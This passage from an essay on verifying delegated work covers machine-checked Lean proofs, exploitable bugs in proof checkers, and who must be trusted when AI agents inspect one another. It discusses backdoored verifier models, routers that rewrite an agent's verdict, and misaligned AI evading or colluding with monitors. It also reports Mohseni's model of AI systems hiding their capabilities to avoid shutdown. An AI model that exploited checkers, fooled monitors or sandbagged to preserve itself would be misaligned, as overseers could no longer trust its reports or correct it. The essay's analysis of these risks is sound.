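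Andrew Sutherland of MIT recorded each machine check as it finished. He reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that nanoda, a checker written separately in the language Rust, accepted the whole proof in 28 minutes on 80 processor threads. Another checker, con-leche, accepted it in just over three minutes on 64 threads. A third, lean4lean, accepted every file, but its agreement is weaker evidence because, according to Reservoir's *Lean-for-Lean*, it is derived directly from Lean's official kernel and likely shares some of the kernel's bugs.

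A successful compile alone would have been poor evidence. In September, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) presented a nonsensical proof that Lean 4.33.1 displayed as correct because of a fault outside the kernel. Sutherland compiled the Riemann proof with the same version. The communities therefore had good reason to run the checkers on an inert export of the proof, which malicious code in the source files could not reach.

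Claude helped both to write the proof and to check it, which a sceptic could still call circular. Sutherland ran the checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) records that Michael Rubinstein at the University of Waterloo also used Claude Code when he confirmed the result separately. But a checker's verdict doesn't depend on who starts it, and both men published what others need to repeat the work without Claude. Sutherland's instructions call for a computer with about 100 GB of memory, which many mathematicians have access to, and anyone who found a real flaw would become famous.

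That opportunity to contradict the result matters a good deal to someone who can't check anything. A farmer can't judge con-leche, but can reasonably think that dozens of people in different institutions would not all report the same false result when anyone with a large computer could expose them.

The opportunity to check a proof depends on having the equipment, and an examiner who borrows the prover's computer has to trust the prover a little. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his own machine ran out of memory, and he could compile the code only after Anthropic lent him one with 96 cores and 500 GB.

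None of these checks explains why the Riemann hypothesis is true. Rubinstein's draft guide to the proof is 265 pages long and still depends on thirteen hypotheses that it doesn't prove. Mathematicians care a great deal about having an explanation, but a relying party doesn't need one if the answer is right.

### Errors in the checkers

Proof checkers contain errors. Tristan Stérin used Claude Opus 4.6 to search several of them for bugs and found seven ways to make Rocq, an older system than Lean, accept an invalid proof of a false theorem. The errors were in Rocq's code, not in the logic it implements. Stérin found no such error in Lean's official kernel.

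On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about a simple rule for generating numbers. According to *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, he had produced it with AI assistance, and it exploited a mistake in how Lean's kernel handled one kind of definition. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of a false statement and reported it. Lean's developers had a fix within an hour.

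The checker nanoda didn't have this bug. If someone had hit the bug by accident, the two programs would probably have disagreed and exposed it. But according to the Lean (2026) release notes, a single proof could exploit the kernel's bug together with an unrelated bug in nanoda, and Kumar demonstrated this too. Independent checkers are therefore much better protection against mistakes than against a prover who can study them all in advance. Wheeler's assumption has the same weakness, because an attacker who knows which second compiler the inspector will use can try to corrupt that compiler too. The cooperative should keep the firm from learning which verifiers it will use.

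The better remedy is a checker that has itself been proved sound. Joachim Breitner created one such checker, con-leche, after the summer's bugs, as he recounts in *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026). People had begun to worry that an AI agent asked for a hard proof might look for a bug to exploit instead. Breitner had never seen an agent try this unless asked to, but he thought the bugs needed a lasting fix. A formal proof now shows that con-leche cannot accept a false theorem, as long as set theory is consistent.

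A program had to check that proof too, which adds another level to the regress. The extra level is still worth having because the proof concerns one fixed program, which experts can study for years and use to check every later theorem. The remaining assumptions are that set theory is consistent, which nearly all mathematics already takes for granted, and that the compiler and hardware work correctly.

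### Why a promise is harder than a theorem

Mathematicians agreed on the statement of the Riemann hypothesis long before anyone proved it, but other statements are not always so settled. Buzzard gives a short, natural-looking Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem, in which no natural numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. It is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. In October, OpenAI released 290 theorems with Lean code, and for about 38 of them the code doesn't state the paper's main result. A recent statement of the classification of finite simple groups depends on around 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library, and Buzzard has yet to meet anyone who claims to have checked them carefully.

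In his view, the best evidence that those definitions are right is that the proof works. A wrong definition would probably have made the theorem false, and nobody can prove a false theorem with a sound checker. Promises lack this safeguard. Defining "reveal the floor" too loosely makes the promise easier to keep, and every check still passes. A ban on writing the figure 200, for instance, would not cover the leak through three offers. Drafting the promise is also partly a negotiation, because the firm benefits from a loose definition and the cooperative from a strict one.

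The promise also concerns the future. Sutherland's file will pass the same checks in ten years, but a verdict on the grain agent may no longer hold once its prompt changes. The zeros of the zeta function don't move in response to how people look for them, whereas a firm that knows how an auditor works can send its rebate by a route the auditor doesn't examine.

Secrecy may matter most in practice. Anyone can download the Riemann proof and contradict the people who approved it, but very few people are allowed to read the grain firm's logs, so few others could point out an auditor's mistake.

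Software with a formal proof can still fail in the parts the proof doesn't cover. jmason.ie (2026) quotes a test of a program that had been proved correct in Lean. In 105 million runs, the proved code had no memory faults, but the tester found two bugs outside it. One let an attacker put the program out of service, because nobody had written a requirement that ruled this out. The other was in the C++ runtime, the supporting software that the proof assumed was correct.

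International agreements have the same difficulty with specifications. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) considers how states could check one another's use of AI chips. Inspectors might confirm beyond doubt that a country used fewer than an agreed number of operations to train a model, but it would take a separate analysis to determine whether that limit makes anyone safer.

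### The trusted base of each delegate

The table lists what the cooperative has to trust when it uses each kind of delegate. The last row covers an AI agent that checks another agent for itself.

| Delegate | People | Keys | Code | Specification | Who could corrupt it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human auditor | The auditor, and the staff who answer questions | The key that signs the opinion | Tools for searching logs and payments | The written promise | The firm, if it chooses and pays the auditor |
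| Certification body | The certifier and its accreditor | The key that signs certificates | The testing software | The published standard | Firms that shop for a lax certifier, or an intruder who gets the key |
| Attested hardware | The chip maker and the company that hosts the machine | Keys inside the chip, and the chip maker's own | The program in the chip, and the cooperative's software for checking reports | The reference hash, and the audit that gives it meaning | Anyone with physical access, or the chip maker |
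| Zero-knowledge proof | The designers and reviewers of the proof system | None for the proof itself in the simplest designs | The software that checks proofs | The agreed model and prompt | Someone who plants or finds a bug, or the firm, if it picks a bad model |
| Proof for each action | The drafters of the contract, and outsiders such as the bank | The keys that attest the sealed environment | The proof checker and the tools | The clauses, and the models of what each tool can do | A drafter who leaves a gap, or anyone with an unlisted channel to buyers |
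| Verifier model | Its developer, and whoever writes its prompt | Attestation keys, if it runs in sealed hardware | Weights that nobody can read | The question and its wording | Its trainer, or the agent whose messages it reads |
| AI agent checking another agent | The developers of both agents | Keys showing which program the other side runs | Its own weights, and the other agent's | Each agent's interpretation of the promise | Either developer, or whoever controls the hardware |

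An AI agent can check signatures and formal proofs for itself, but unlike the cooperative, it also has to trust its own training. If both agents run on the same rented model, a backdoor in that model could make the inspecting agent overlook exactly what it should find. People also misjudge one another, but not because the other side's supplier built their judgement.

The agent may not even receive its own model's output intact. Many agents reach a rented model through a router, an intermediary that forwards requests to several developers. Xie, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Proxy Knows Too Much* that a router has access to every message unencrypted and can rewrite the replies, and that it might do so only under conditions that an auditor's tests never trigger. A router could therefore change an inspecting agent's "reject" to "accept".

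Xie and colleagues move the part of the router that handles messages into attested hardware and keep it to 851 lines of code. Attestation only identifies the code, so somebody must still read it. In a small trial, two ordinary coding agents looked for ten violations that the researchers had planted. One found eight and the other found all ten. The code is short enough that a cooperative could have it read several times, by people and by models from different developers.

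The cooperative does best to combine several delegates, each of which a different person would have to corrupt. Baker and colleagues propose this on a much larger scale, with six largely independent layers of verification. Three are technical: security features in the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use. The others are whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. A supplier that hides a flaw in a chip has no influence over a whistleblower in the data centre. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the technical layers until research has advanced a good deal, but that the human layers could start with little preparation.

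For the grain agent, a firm that had bribed its auditor would still have to defeat the attested hardware in a cloud company's building. But using different kinds of delegates doesn't protect against a loose specification. If they all work from the same loose definition of disclosure, they will all approve the same leak, even though each has done its job correctly. The cooperative should therefore take the most care over the wording, which is also the part it can judge best, because it knows what a buyer could do with a hint even if it may not understand attestation.

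### Verdicts without leverage

Even a verdict that the cooperative has every reason to believe is useful only if the cooperative can act on it. Suppose a leaky agent would cost it $30,000 a harvest, and a human broker would charge $10,000 more than the agent. If there is a 10% chance that the agent leaks, a perfect inspection is worth up to $2,000 a year, because one year in ten it saves the cooperative $20,000. If brokers become scarce and charge $30,000 more, the inspection is worth nothing, because the cooperative would keep using the agent even after learning that it leaked.

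Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, a paper from November, studies this situation for humanity as a whole. In the model, people and AI systems bargain over a fixed stock of resources. Let h be the share people need to be as well off as they were before AI. Let θ be the AI's independence, the fraction of its full output that it could produce without human help. Let γ be the cost that people could impose if bargaining failed, as a fraction of what the AI could produce with all the resources. An AI that doesn't care about people will leave them as well off as before only if

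h < (1 − θ) + γ.

The right-hand side is people's leverage. The first part is what the AI would lose without their help, and the second is the damage they could do. Suppose AI makes resources ten times as productive in human hands, so that h is 10% in Mohseni's formula. If the AI depends on people for 30% of its output, they may not need any threat. Once it no longer needs them, γ has to exceed 10%, so being able to impose a cost of 20% is enough. But if the AI then becomes ten times as capable while h and the absolute cost stay the same, γ falls to 2%, and the AI will accept no agreement that leaves people as well off as before.

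Verification comes into the model through sanctions. Suppose aligned AI systems leave people a share a of the resources, and misaligned ones keep everything and so grow faster. Monitors detect a misaligned system with probability q and take away a fraction σ of its resources. Misaligned systems spread if

σq < a.

This calculation multiplies the chance of discovery by the penalty, as the cooperative's calculation about bribes did. If a is 10% and monitors catch 90% of misaligned systems, the penalty must be at least 11% of what those systems hold. If people can take only 5%, even perfect detection would not be enough.

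The result is worse if the monitors are AI systems from the same population, because some of them will be misaligned too. Suppose the expected sanction σq would be 20% if every monitor were sound. Misaligned systems then die out if they make up less than half of the population and take over if they make up more. Mohseni recommends drawing monitors from outside the population they watch.

Leverage can also make the evidence unreliable. If people would shut down any AI they knew to be highly capable, even a well-meaning AI that valued its continued operation would have reason to hide its ability. In Mohseni's model, when such systems are not too common and hiding is easy enough, all of them hide, and the evaluation no longer reveals capability. Similarly, if the cooperative dismissed a firm over any fault, however minor, the firm's engineers might stop mentioning faults to the auditor.

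Mohseni states the model's assumptions but doesn't prove them. The main one is that AI becomes less dependent on people as it becomes more capable. An AI that could get what it wanted without touching anything people have would leave them no worse off. And if AI systems remain tools, the other party to the bargain is whoever controls them. The cooperative is in that position today, because it is bargaining with a grain firm that still needs grain.

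Mohseni argues that courts can protect people who have lost their leverage only if somebody enforces the law against a party far more capable than those people. The enforcer would be either another AI, whose own motives then matter, or a constraint built into the first AI. The sceptics' regress therefore returns at enforcement, where adding more inspectors doesn't help.

Mohseni advises settling binding terms early, while people can still refuse to go ahead. That favours barriers and deposits agreed before the season over reports that arrive after it. Clients also have more leverage when they act together. In the model, an AI that can get the same input from several competing groups need not offer any of them more than they would have without a deal. If a single cooperative walks away, the grain firm loses one client out of 300, which it might well accept to keep a profitable habit. If the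 clients are already paying for an audit together, they should also agree beforehand that they will all leave if it fails.
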